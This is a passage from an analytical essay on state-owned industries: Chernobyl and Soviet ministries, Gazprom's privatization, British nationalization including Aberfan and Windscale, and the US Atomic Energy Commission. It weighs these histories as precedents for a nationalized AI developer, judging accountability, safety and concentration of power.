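The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. A length of graphite hung below each rod's absorbing section. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so lowering a fully raised rod pushed graphite into the water at the bottom of the reactor and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Research after the accident showed that if operators had raised nearly all the rods, leaving the equivalent of only seven in the reactor, the emergency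 shutdown would speed up the reaction for its first eight seconds.

Specialists had plenty of warning, as INSAG-7 records:

| Date | Warning | Response before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | An accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, releases radioactivity | Officials blame a manufacturing defect |
| 1976 | The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, calls for a faster shutdown system | Nobody installs one |
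| 1980 | The design institute lists conditions that make the reactor unstable, including some at low power | The designers set no minimum power |
| Late 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor reveal the control rod fault | The chief designer announces a limit on raising the rods, but nobody imposes it |
| December 1984 | A government council approves partial safety improvements | Its experts overlook features that later contribute to the accident |

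The designers, the Kurchatov Institute and a commission of the nuclear ministry therefore each knew of serious faults, but operators knew much less. Operators at other RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. In 1984 the chief designer wrote to the plants about his planned limit on the rods, but nobody changed the operating instructions or explained the danger. Many specialists apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA's advisers called it "reprehensible" that the rod fault had gone uncorrected for so long.

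The Shteynberg commission is inconsistent about how much the designers understood. It concludes in one passage that they knew the full danger and kept it from the operators, and in another that they had never calculated the consequences and did not foresee a disaster. The second account seems more likely for most of them, but it hardly excuses them, because the Kurchatov Institute had warned in December 1983 that further analysis would probably reveal more dangerous situations.

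On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They ran the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 and raised too many control rods. A rule required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, but they thought its purpose was to spread power evenly, and the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes. When they pressed the emergency button to lower the rods, the rods probably helped destroy the reactor. The IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had acted very unwisely, though no rule had forbidden low power. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed even the revised account.

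Concern for output had influenced the reactor's design from the start. Planners rated the RBMK worst of three candidates for Chernobyl on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to get. The designers accepted a high void coefficient to get more energy from the fuel. They also rejected the usual fast shutdown in most emergencies because the grid depended heavily on these plants. Bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to put production first.

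The regulator, the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety, could not correct this. Until 1984 it belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, so the ministry that designed the reactor also oversaw its safety. The rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards, but they listed none for Chernobyl, so officially there was nothing to correct. Three supervisory bodies approved the safety report in 1975. Even after the regulator left the ministry, it lacked the independence and resources to stand up to the ministries that built and ran the plants.

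In 1987 a court sentenced Dyatlov and two of his superiors at the plant to ten years in prison. The Politburo had removed several higher-ranking officials, including the head of the regulator and a deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, but no public trial examined the reactor's design. Slavsky retired in 1986 at the age of 88.

### How the gas ministry became Gazprom

The Soviet gas ministry outlasted the Soviet state by becoming a company. In 1989 it became a state concern called Gazprom, headed by the minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin (*OAO Gazprom*). Euromoney's *Colossus on the road to market* describes the conversion as a plan by the industry's managers to escape the ministry and Party bureaucrats. Johnson's *Spontaneous Privatization in the Soviet Union* describes managers elsewhere similarly acquiring property rights that had belonged to ministries, planners and the Party.

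Gazprom's leaders argued against breaking up the company because wells, pipelines and storage formed one technical system. Донин and Николаев (2016), in *«Газпром»*, report that the industry's main production figures rose while it was a state concern. The argument had some merit, but it also helped the people making it keep control of a monopoly. Chernomyrdin became Russia's prime minister in December 1992, and two months later his government made Gazprom a joint-stock company. His former deputy, Rem Vyakhirev, ran both the board and the management, according to Gazprom's *Company history in brief*.

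Gazprom's privatization left the state with 40% of the shares. Ordinary Russians could exchange vouchers for some of the rest, but Euromoney reports that roughly 30% of the company went through closed auctions to organizations the managers had approved. Until 1996 nobody could trade Gazprom shares without the managers' written consent. The managers also controlled the state's votes, under a secret agreement between Vyakhirev and a deputy prime minister. Boris Nemtsov, a reforming deputy prime minister, discovered the agreement and cancelled it in 1997, but company officials still held seven of the eleven board seats.

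Some assets passed to the leaders' families. The Moscow Times' *Gazprom Assets A Family Affair* describes a company called Interprocom, which held 10% of a venture that was to supply Hungary with about $23 billion worth of gas. In 1998 five people, including Chernomyrdin's son and Vyakhirev's daughter, bought 90% of Interprocom's owner in equal shares for about $2.50 in total. Boris Fyodorov, a board member and former finance minister, estimated that Gazprom lost $2 billion to $3 billion a year to corruption, nepotism and theft. He was a determined critic of the management, so his estimate is less reliable than the sale documents.

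The same managers kept gas flowing through years of economic collapse, even though only about a tenth of their Russian customers paid in cash. But the Soviet public had paid for the business that enriched them. *Gazprom*, a Stanford University study, notes that the gas ministry had developed nearly all the fields and pipelines the company inherited. President Vladimir Putin replaced Vyakhirev in 2001, and the state regained a majority of the shares in 2005. Control passed from one small group to another, and the study describes the resulting company as "a monopoly controlled by the Kremlin".

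### What the ministries achieved

The ministries were very good at a few things. Spies helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. It reached rough nuclear parity by the 1970s. It connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954. It launched the first satellite in October 1957, five days after the explosion at Mayak, and sent the first person into space in 1961.

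The state could send its best engineers and scarcest materials to a project and keep paying for years. Ericson credits the command economy with achieving its leaders' highest priorities, including wartime mobilization and rebuilding after the war, though everything else suffered greatly. Supporters of a national AI project can reasonably point to this record. But the same rivalry that set ministries against one another also weakened the Soviet attempt to land on the Moon. Leading rocket designers backed competing projects and quarrelled over engines, and the N1 Moon rocket failed on all four launches.

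### Ownership, one-party rule and secrecy

Chernobyl's operators might have lacked important information under private ownership too. Operators at Three Mile Island, a privately owned American plant, misread an accident in 1979 partly because nobody had properly warned them about a similar incident at another plant in 1977. But a presidential commission published its findings on the accident within seven months, whereas the Soviet government hid Kyshtym for 32 years. Censorship and one-party rule explain most of that difference.

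State ownership contributed in other ways. The same government owned the reactor's designer and its operator, employed the regulator and wanted the electricity. No private insurer or independent buyer could demand a safer design. A democracy can also give one body conflicting duties, but its parliament and press are more likely to expose the conflict. The ratchet effect came more from central planning than from state ownership, so a state company that sells in a market may largely avoid it.

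Gazprom's managers captured the company after one-party rule had ended, when Russia had competitive elections and newspapers that investigated the managers. Elections did little to prevent this while Gazprom's former head ran the government and Gazprom's managers voted the state's shares in the company.

### The Soviet Union on the three tests

Accountability was very poor. Managers could go to prison for failure, but the state decided which failures to acknowledge. Villagers near Mayak could not seek compensation for the accident there because the state had not officially acknowledged it. After Chernobyl, the public first heard that the operators were to blame, and a fuller account appeared only as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

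Output repeatedly took priority over safety. The Mayak plant dumped waste to make plutonium sooner, and the RBMK reactor's designers accepted known dangers to save fuel and keep the electricity supply steady. The designers already knew how to make the reactor safer, since officials announced the main technical improvements less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident.

Power was highly concentrated in the Party leadership, but less than it appeared on paper. Ministries could hide information from Gosplan, resist orders and defend their budgets. Their independence did not help the public, because ministries fought over resources and had little reason to expose one another's accidents. When the Party lost control, the people running the gas industry were best placed to take it over.

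## Britain: the nationalized industries after 1945

The Labour government that took office in 1945 nationalized coal, electricity, gas, the railways and much of the steel industry within six years. Like the Soviet ministries, most of the new enterprises were national monopolies. But Britain had competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, so its record helps separate the effects of state ownership from those of one-party rule.

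### Morrison's public corporation

Herbert Morrison, the minister who directed the programme, preferred to have public corporations, rather than government departments, run whole industries. A public corporation is a state-owned body whose board is appointed by a minister, manages the industry at arm's length from the government and reports to Parliament. *Power Failure* (Woodhouse, 2026) says the design was meant to secure freedom from political interference, the Treasury and the profit motive. Under the Electricity Act 1947, for example, the industry could borrow from private investors with a Treasury guarantee and only had to break even "taking one year with another".

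Morrison argued in the House of Commons in October 1950 that civil servants are slow because any mistake may embarrass their minister (*Socialised Industries*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament). A board could decide quickly and sometimes get things wrong "without causing an immediate Parliamentary crisis". In return, members of Parliament had to give up detailed questions. A minister would answer for matters within his own powers, such as appointments, borrowing and research programmes, while the board handled daily business. Morrison also opposed a parliamentary committee that could summon board members, because he thought it would make them as cautious as civil servants.

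Some MPs never accepted this bargain. That December, one told Morrison to drop "the humbug of pretending" that parliamentary questions made the industries accountable (Hansard, 1950). Morrison's case was good for decisions about prices or train timetables, which a board can correct the next month. It was much weaker for coal tips and nuclear reactors, where more caution would have helped.

### How ministers controlled the boards

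Ministers could veto large investments and give boards formal directions in the national interest, but they had to defend any direction in Parliament. *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* (Tutton, 2019) finds that ministers hardly ever gave one. They preferred to persuade boards in private, which let them intervene often and avoid scrutiny. *State holding companies* (Roy, 1974) lists investment, purchasing, prices and staffing as the usual subjects of this informal control, and finance as the main way of exercising it.

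In the mid-1960s Frederick Lee, the Minister of Power, told MPs that he had never needed to issue a general direction. When one of them brought up past interference with coal prices and London fares, Lee replied, "Yes, of course, Governments have intervened." He added that without such intervention the country would lose one of the benefits of nationalization (Hansard, *Nationalised Industries General*).

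Ministers were especially tempted to intervene in prices and wages. During a currency crisis in 1957, the Chancellor asked all the nationalized industries to freeze their prices, and later governments pressed them to hold down wages too. In the 1970s the electricity boards wanted to raise off-peak prices so they could stop relying on subsidies. The energy secretary apparently agreed, but MPs on both sides accused him of breaking faith, and he asked the industry to wait. It did so without demanding a formal direction.

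Ministers could also distance themselves from unpopular decisions. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told MPs in 1948 that Parliament had set up the corporations so that it would not have day-to-day control of them (Hansard (1948)). The MP who attacked Morrison in 1950 complained that ministers evaded questions by disclaiming responsibility, which also blocked further questions on the same subject. A minister could take credit for a low price and leave the board to explain the loss. British ministers could intervene and then disclaim responsibility, whereas Norway's passive ministry could at least plead ignorance about Equinor.

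The boards also lost their financial freedom. From 1956 the Treasury replaced private investors as their main lender, and in 1961 it began to demand a return on the money. The head of the Electricity Council accepted a target of 8%. Boards now had to earn a commercial return while ministers pressed them to keep prices down.

The nationalized industries still won some arguments with ministers. In the late 1940s Hugh Gaitskell, then the minister responsible, wanted to charge more for electricity at peak times to reduce power cuts. The electricity board wanted to keep bills low for working-class households, and Gaitskell gave way. Woodhouse counts this as a success for independence, though economists might side with Gaitskell. In 1961 the electricity industry broke a national wage freeze under pressure from its unions.

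Parliament set up a Select Committee on Nationalised Industries in 1956, despite Morrison's earlier objections. In 1968 the committee published a report on ministerial control, and the Labour MP Arthur Palmer read parts of it aloud in a debate seven years later (Hansard (1975)). The committee found a "lack of clarity about purposes and responsibilities" and, in some cases, a breakdown of confidence between boards and ministries. It attributed the deeper trouble to a failure to understand the purpose of ministerial control, and recommended a single minister for all the nationalized industries. Palmer disagreed with that recommendation and wanted Parliament to rewrite the laws to make clear who was responsible for which decisions.

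The committee could not examine everything the state owned. In 1969 the government refused to let it investigate three aircraft companies and British Petroleum, in which the state was a large shareholder. Fred Peart, the minister who managed Commons business, argued that public examination would put them at a disadvantage against rivals that did not face it (Hansard's *Nationalised Industries Select Committee*). Any state-owned company with private competitors can make the same argument.

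In 1976 an official economic body proposed "Policy Councils" to stand between ministers and the industries' boards, but the government rejected them. Ministers accepted a similar separation only in the 1980s and 1990s, when they sold the utilities and appointed independent regulators. Two former energy regulators told Tutton that ministers had not seriously interfered in the early years. The arrangement came under strain in the mid-2000s, when the government wanted more renewable power but did not want to admit that this would raise bills.

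### Coal deaths before and after 1947

The National Coal Board took over Britain's mines on 1 January 1947. Ministers' answers in Hansard (1942), Hansard (1964) and Hansard (1988) let readers compare accident rates before and after the takeover. The 1970 figures cover the whole mining industry, and the definition of a serious injury may have changed.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | Serious injuries per 1,000 workers a year |
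|---|---|---|
| 1913–1922 | 1.15 | 4.4 |
| 1923–1932 | 1.05 | 4.1 |
| 1933–1941 | 1.12 | 4.0 |
| 1947 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 1957 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 1963 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| 1970 | 0.30 | 2.1 |

Under private owners, the miners' death rate had barely changed for almost thirty years. By 1963 it was less than half its level in 1933–1941, but about two-fifths of that fall had already happened by 1947, the Board's first year. Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, puts the rate the Board inherited at 80 per 100,000, in which case nearly half the fall came before nationalization. The government had directed how the mines were run since 1942 while the owners kept their property, so wartime control without ownership may explain part of the fall.

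The death rate kept falling after 1947. It is measured per worker, so mechanization does not lower it simply by raising output, as it does the Chinese rate per ton. But machinery and safety law also changed in those years, and old pits closed. Death rates can also fall under private ownership. French mining companies cut theirs by roughly two-fifths between 1885 and the end of the century.

*Changing Communities and Collieries* nevertheless calls nationalization an "unambiguous success" on this question and credits the unions. Private owners had kept forceful union representatives out in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1947 miners had a better chance of being heard when they objected to dangerous work. This is the best reason to give public ownership part of the credit, since it also helps explain why the rate had been flat before the war. It is impossible to say how much credit, because Britain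 had no private coal industry left for comparison.

Accident figures also leave out the miners who died slowly from coal dust. For *Reinvention or Renewal*, Johnston and McIvor interviewed 25 miners who had worked in dust and compared their accounts with the archives. The Board spent money on protection, but the researchers found a wide gap between its policy and what happened in the workplace.

### Aberfan

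On 21 October 1966, a waste tip from the Merthyr Vale colliery slid down a mountainside into the village of Aberfan in South Wales. It engulfed a farm, around twenty houses and part of the junior school, according to Johnes and McLean's *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*. It killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren.

The Board had started this tip in 1958, on top of a stream. A neighbouring tip had slid in 1944, when the colliery was still private, and the new one slipped in 1963. That year a council engineer warned the Board in writing about the danger from coal slurry behind the village's schools, but the Board kept using the tip until the disaster. The Board had no policy for siting or inspecting tips, and the law did not require one.

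Five days after the slide, the government appointed a tribunal under a senior judge. It sat for 76 days and concluded that "Blame for the disaster rests upon the National Coal Board", as Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal* records. It named nine officials and put their failures down to ignorance and incompetence, not malice. The tribunal also complained, in a passage quoted in Brown's *After Aberfan*, that the Board had "stubbornly resisted every attempt to lay the blame" on it.

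Lord Robens, the Board's chairman, was a former trade unionist and Labour politician. He reached the village about 36 hours after the slide and said on television that nobody had known about the stream beneath the tip, although local people had known about it and maps showed it. He stood by this claim when he testified, and the tribunal rejected it. By the end of the hearings he had conceded that the Board was at fault.

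Robens offered to resign after the tribunal reported in August 1967. Richard Marsh, the Minister of Power, kept him on, and the Labour MP Leo Abse called their exchange of letters "a disgraceful spectacle". Robens remained chairman until 1971. In 1970 the government chose him to lead a national inquiry into safety at work, which shaped the law Britain passed in 1974. None of the nine officials was prosecuted or lost a job, and Times Higher Education's *The debt owed to Aberfan* adds that the Board did not demote anyone.

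Other tips still stood above the village, and the Board refused to pay for removing them. It claimed the work would cost £3 million, although one of its own technical reports had put the figure at £1 million, according to Times Higher Education. The Board maintained that the tips were safe, but Margaret Thatcher, then the Conservatives' new spokeswoman on power, told the Commons that the tribunal had found one of them "at a very low factor of safety".

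Part of the money came from the victims' disaster fund, to which the public had given about £1.6 million in almost 90,000 donations, according to AGU (2016), a blog of the American Geophysical Union. Under heavy government pressure, the trustees secretly agreed to contribute £150,000 towards removing the tips. The blog calls this "unquestionably unlawful", while the political scientist Iain McLean thinks it was probably unlawful. The Board paid only about £160,000 in compensation for deaths, injuries and damaged property.

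The full story emerged in 1997, after the government's files became public. The new Labour government returned the £150,000 that year without adjusting it for three decades of inflation. The Welsh government gave another £1.5 million in 2007.

### Why the Board resisted the public

Nationalization gave the Coal Board a public purpose but left it with a private company's reasons to deny liability. If it accepted that the remaining tips at Aberfan were dangerous, it might have to make many others safe across the coalfields. It was losing customers to oil, had financial targets to meet, and had no separate budget for protecting people who lived near its mines.

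The Ministry of Power could have overruled the Board, but it depended on the Board's chairman, Robens. The government was closing pits quickly and needed a chairman who could close them without a national strike, and Robens's union background made him hard to replace. The civil servant who handled his resignation offer and the dispute over the tips was a deputy head of the ministry's coal division. The villagers were therefore appealing to officials whose main job was to look after the coal industry.

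Welsh mining MPs were in a difficult position too, because they had wanted public ownership for most of their lives. McLean, in the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, calls the parliamentary debate "painful and inconclusive" and describes how one after another struggled to come to terms with what the Board had done. They might have found it easier to attack a private mine owner.

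Morrison's design also let ministers and the Board each refer the public to the other. Ministers could treat the tips as the Board's business. In March 1968, seven months after the tribunal's report, an MP told the Commons that the Board's chairman claimed to answer to the nation as a whole, not to individual ministers (Hansard 1968). But the nation could dismiss him only through a minister, and the minister had just declined to do so.

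### The Windscale fire

At Windscale, on England's northwest coast, the state was both the owner and the military customer. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation, ran two reactors there that made plutonium for British bombs. Staff periodically heated the reactors' graphite to safely release the energy that neutrons had built up in it. In October 1957, the first reactor caught fire during this procedure. It released radioactive iodine, caesium and strontium, and officials confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*.

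The Authority appointed the inquiry into its own accident, with the approval of Harold Macmillan, the prime minister. Sir William Penney, who ran the country's nuclear weapons research, chaired it. The other three members were the deputy director of the Authority's laboratory at Harwell and two members of the Authority's panel of engineering consultants (Hansard (1957)). The committee interviewed 37 people and finished in nine days.

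Despite these ties, Penney's committee was frank. It found that the staff had heated the graphite a second time too soon and too fast. But management was as much at fault as the people on duty. The committee found that the staff had no proper manual for the procedure and that their instruments did not measure the hottest parts of the reactor. It also criticized how the Authority had divided responsibility for the reactors.

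On 8 November Macmillan told the Commons that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he published only a "less technical version" of the committee's account. The original stayed secret until January 1988, according to a reprint of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. Files released then showed that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after advisers warned that the report would damage confidence in the nuclear industry (Learning on Screen, *Windscale accident papers released*, 1988). He was also trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and did not want to give Congress a reason to refuse.

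A minister replied in 1988 that the files contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the Windscale fire (Hansard (1988)). That may have been true by then, but voters in 1957 had only the government's version. British secrecy was much less harmful than Soviet secrecy about Mayak, because people near Windscale learned of the fire within days and the milk ban protected their children. The government mainly hid how badly the Authority had managed its reactors.

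Before the fire, the physicist Sir John Cockcroft had insisted on filters at the top of the reactor chimneys. Some colleagues thought this a waste of money, but the filters caught part of the radioactive dust. Afterwards Parliament created an inspectorate to license nuclear reactors, though the 1959 law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own reactors.

### What the tribunal and Parliament achieved

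A defender of the British system can point out that the Coal Board's story was discredited. A judge questioned its chairman in public, and the government published a report condemning the Board, even though nationalizing coal had been central to its own party's programme. Parliament then regulated tips by law in 1969, and Britain has had no disaster like Aberfan since. The Soviet Union offered the villagers near Mayak nothing comparable.

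Private ownership had not served Welsh mining villages better. After an explosion killed 439 miners at Senghenydd in 1913, magistrates fined the manager £24 and the company £10. A private owner of the Aberfan tip would probably have fought the tribunal too.

This defence is convincing about the causes of the disaster, but less so about what the Board, the ministry and the trustees settled in private after the tribunal. The tribunal could not dismiss Robens or make anyone remove a tip, and Parliament, which could have pressed the government, held an inconclusive debate. The pressure on the disaster fund remained largely hidden for thirty years. Where the government could invoke national security, as at Windscale, there was no public hearing.

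### Britain on the three tests

Britain was good at finding out what had gone wrong in its nationalized industries, except when the enterprise was part of the weapons programme, but it was poor at holding anyone responsible. After the Aberfan disaster killed 144 people, the chairman of the National Coal Board kept his post, and the victims' charity helped pay to make the village safe. In ordinary business, ministers pressed boards informally, so voters could not tell which of them had made a decision.

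The safety record was better for miners than for people living near the mines. Deaths underground fell substantially, and public ownership probably helped by strengthening the unions. The people of Aberfan had no union to represent them against the National Coal Board, and their council's warnings did not stop the Board from tipping waste above the village. At Windscale, the reactor's operators lacked the instruments and instructions they needed while the state was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb.

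Nationalization concentrated control within each industry. In coal, for example, one Board replaced hundreds of colliery companies. It concentrated political power much less, because boards and unions could defy ministers and voters could change the government. After winning the 1951 election, the Conservatives began selling the steel industry back to private owners. By March 1955, almost three-fifths of the nationalized steel plants were in private hands again, according to *Nationalized Industries and Services*.

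## The United States: the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States set up a state monopoly on nuclear technology while Britain was nationalizing its coal mines. From 1947 to 1975 one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made the country's nuclear weapons, ran its reactor research and eventually licensed private power stations. It is the closest American precedent for a nationalized AI developer, because nuclear technology was new, dangerous and valuable to the military. Advocates of a national AI project often cite the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Commission inherited that project's plants and laboratories.

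### What became public property

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The Act revoked patents on nuclear weapons, with compensation for the holders, and made it illegal to build such weapons without the Commission's authorization. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore.

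The army had built most of the atomic plants with public money, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mainly moved them from one part of the government to another, and few private investors lost anything. Nationalizing Anthropic or OpenAI would be a much bigger step, because both were built mostly with private money.

The fiercest argument was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. In October 1945 President Harry Truman's administration backed a bill that the War Department had drafted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, Truman later privately withdrew his support, and his staff worried that the bill would leave him little power to remove the people running the programme. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut wrote a rival bill that put five civilian commissioners in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

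The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. Their liaison committee could take its objections to the Commission's decisions as far as the president. The president could also order the Commission to hand over bombs, so civilian custody depended on his support. Truman refused to give it up in 1948, but transfers began in 1951, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

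### State laboratories with private operators

The Commission owned its plants and laboratories but hired companies and universities to run them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. At the start of 1947 the Commission inherited about 4,000 government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. Contractors had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules.

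Having outside operators run the laboratories let the government own nuclear weapons without putting the scientists on civil service pay, and let it replace an operator without closing a laboratory. Some staff also kept the independence of academics. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Livermore laboratory argued publicly that the Commission's radiation limits would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but in 1971 the Commission proposed cutting permitted emissions from power stations about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010).

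A drawback was that the Commission and its contractors wanted to avoid lawsuits. In September 1947 the Commission's acting medical adviser proposed releasing medical papers freely only if they would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the Commission or its contractors. The 1995 *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed, describes this proposal.

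### How the overseer became an advocate

Congress supervised the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. Most congressional committees serve one chamber, but this one wrote atomic legislation for both and supplied the negotiators when the chambers disagreed. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1951 it also had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them. The committee demanded nearly all the Commission's information and usually got it, unlike Norway's oil ministry, which asked Equinor for too little.

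Other members of Congress knew much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. According to a 1974 White House memo in the Ford Library, many members of Congress still felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters.

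The committee used its knowledge mostly to speed the programme up. In late 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, then the committee's chairman, lobbied for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work to go ahead. In 1956 two committee members introduced a bill to make the Commission build six experimental power stations, each of a different design. The bill narrowly failed but put pressure on the Commission to show results.

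Time's *Dangerous Deadlock* called the Joint Committee "an effective board of directors" for the atomic programme in 1953. The comparison is useful because directors supervise a company but also want it to grow. Committee members helped settle policies before the Commission announced them, so they would share the blame for any failure. They could serve indefinitely without giving up other committee posts, and few left. Members who had built their reputations on atomic energy had little reason to question it, and colleagues without access to the secrets could not easily contradict them.

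A 1961 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that the essence of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was its "positive sense of mission". The committee was supposed to oversee the programme, but it was captured without bribery. Access to secrets is not enough for legislators to supervise a programme, because they also need a reason to use what they learn against it.

### Secrecy about human experiments

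Under the 1946 Act, information about making atomic weapons, fissionable material or nuclear power was secret from the moment it was created, unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Anyone who passed on such information with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The government had good reasons to hide bomb designs from the Soviet Union, but officials soon used secrecy to protect themselves as well.

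By early 1947 doctors in the wartime programme had injected seventeen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. When the new Commission discovered this, an official warned on 28 February that publishing one of the reports on the injections could bring a "devastating lawsuit". According to the Advisory Committee, the Commission kept the report secret even though a former deputy medical director of the wartime programme had recommended releasing it.

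A memo that April made this caution general policy. It told staff to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) reported. Until at least 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical papers before release.

The Commission also adopted strict ethical rules that year. Researchers had to expect a possible benefit to the patient and document the patient's consent. All seventeen injections had broken both rules, so the Commission had a new reason to hide them. The public could not see a full report on the injections until 1971, even though the Commission's plutonium safety procedures relied on the report's data.

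The injections were not typical of the several thousand human radiation experiments that the Advisory Committee found the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974, the great majority of them to advance biomedical science. After about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of such research, but officials concealed information in other ways. They told researchers to keep unclassified information from the press, and they used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for research on fallout. In 1986, according to Idaho National Laboratory, congressional investigators described 31 experiments on about 695 people, but a presidential inquiry did not begin until 1994.

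### People near the plants, mines and test site

Hanford's managers had to choose between safety and output within two years of the Commission's creation. In 1948 an official there noted that one radioactive sample from the nearby town of Richland was at least ten times "hotter than average". The country had few nuclear weapons and wanted more plutonium, and a committee decided that production could continue for six weeks while staff worked on the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). The remedies apparently did not fully work.

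The Commission began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951. On 19 May 1953 a test called Harry sent a radioactive cloud over St George, Utah, a town of about 5,000 people. Officials told residents to stay indoors for a few hours, but the Commission insisted in public that the tests were safe. In 1957 it issued a booklet advising people who lived near the site not to worry about fallout. It had agreed to tell makers of photographic film where fallout was likely to land, because Kodak had complained of damage to its products. The Commission gave no such warning to families whose children drank local milk, the main route by which radioactive iodine reached the thyroid, whereas British officials confiscated milk after the Windscale fire.

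Federal scientists estimated in the 1990s that iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers across the country. The range is wide because the scientists had to reconstruct doses from decades earlier and because doctors cannot tell which cancers came from the tests.

People harmed by the tests found it very hard to win in court. More than 4,000 sheep died in southern Utah and Nevada in the spring of 1953, and their owners lost a lawsuit three years later. In 1982 the judge in that case ruled that government officials had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned his ruling. In 1984 another judge found the government negligent in ten cancer cases. An appeals court reversed that decision because American law protects the government from lawsuits over many policy decisions. A private owner could not have used that defence. Congress apologized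 and offered compensation in 1990.

The state created the uranium mining industry, although the miners worked for private companies. The Advisory Committee records that in 1948 the Commission promised to buy, at a guaranteed price, all the ore that companies could mine, which set off a rush to the Colorado Plateau. Doctors already knew that European uranium miners had high rates of lung cancer, and better ventilation would have reduced the danger. But the Commission maintained that it had no authority over safety in private mines, although it was their main customer and could have required ventilation in its contracts. Several hundred miners died of lung cancer.

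### The dual mandate

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear power stations. It told the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The Commission, which was still making bombs, now had the kind of dual mandate that Norway later avoided in its oil industry.

The conflict surfaced two years later. A group of electricity companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's independent safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The Commission refused to give Michigan's governor the safety report,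 and on 2 August 1956 it approved a conditional permit by three votes to one.

One commissioner in the majority admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said waiting might delay "a very important program". The majority relied on the company's promise to settle the safety questions before it started the reactor. The plant eventually opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though without a serious release of radiation.

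The Joint Committee was furious that it had learned of the safety report by accident. In 1957 it got a law passed that made the advisers' reports public and required hearings on every reactor application. This is the best evidence that the committee was not completely captured. But its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was also feuding with Strauss, and the same law protected reactor owners with $500 million of government insurance. The committee's staff had considered separating promotion from regulation but advised against it because a new regulator would struggle to find qualified people.

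### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload rose about sixfold or more. The new reactors were also much larger. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel in a large reactor might melt through the containment building, the last barrier protecting the public. Safety therefore depended on an emergency system that would quickly pump in more water.

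The Commission had planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to test such accidents, but it moved money from this work to fast breeder reactors, which it wanted more urgently. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. When they let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

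The tests showed that the methods used to predict such accidents were unreliable, but they did not prove that existing systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, describe how the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. The Commission was asking President Richard Nixon to support its breeder reactor and did not want a safety controversy to delay new licences.

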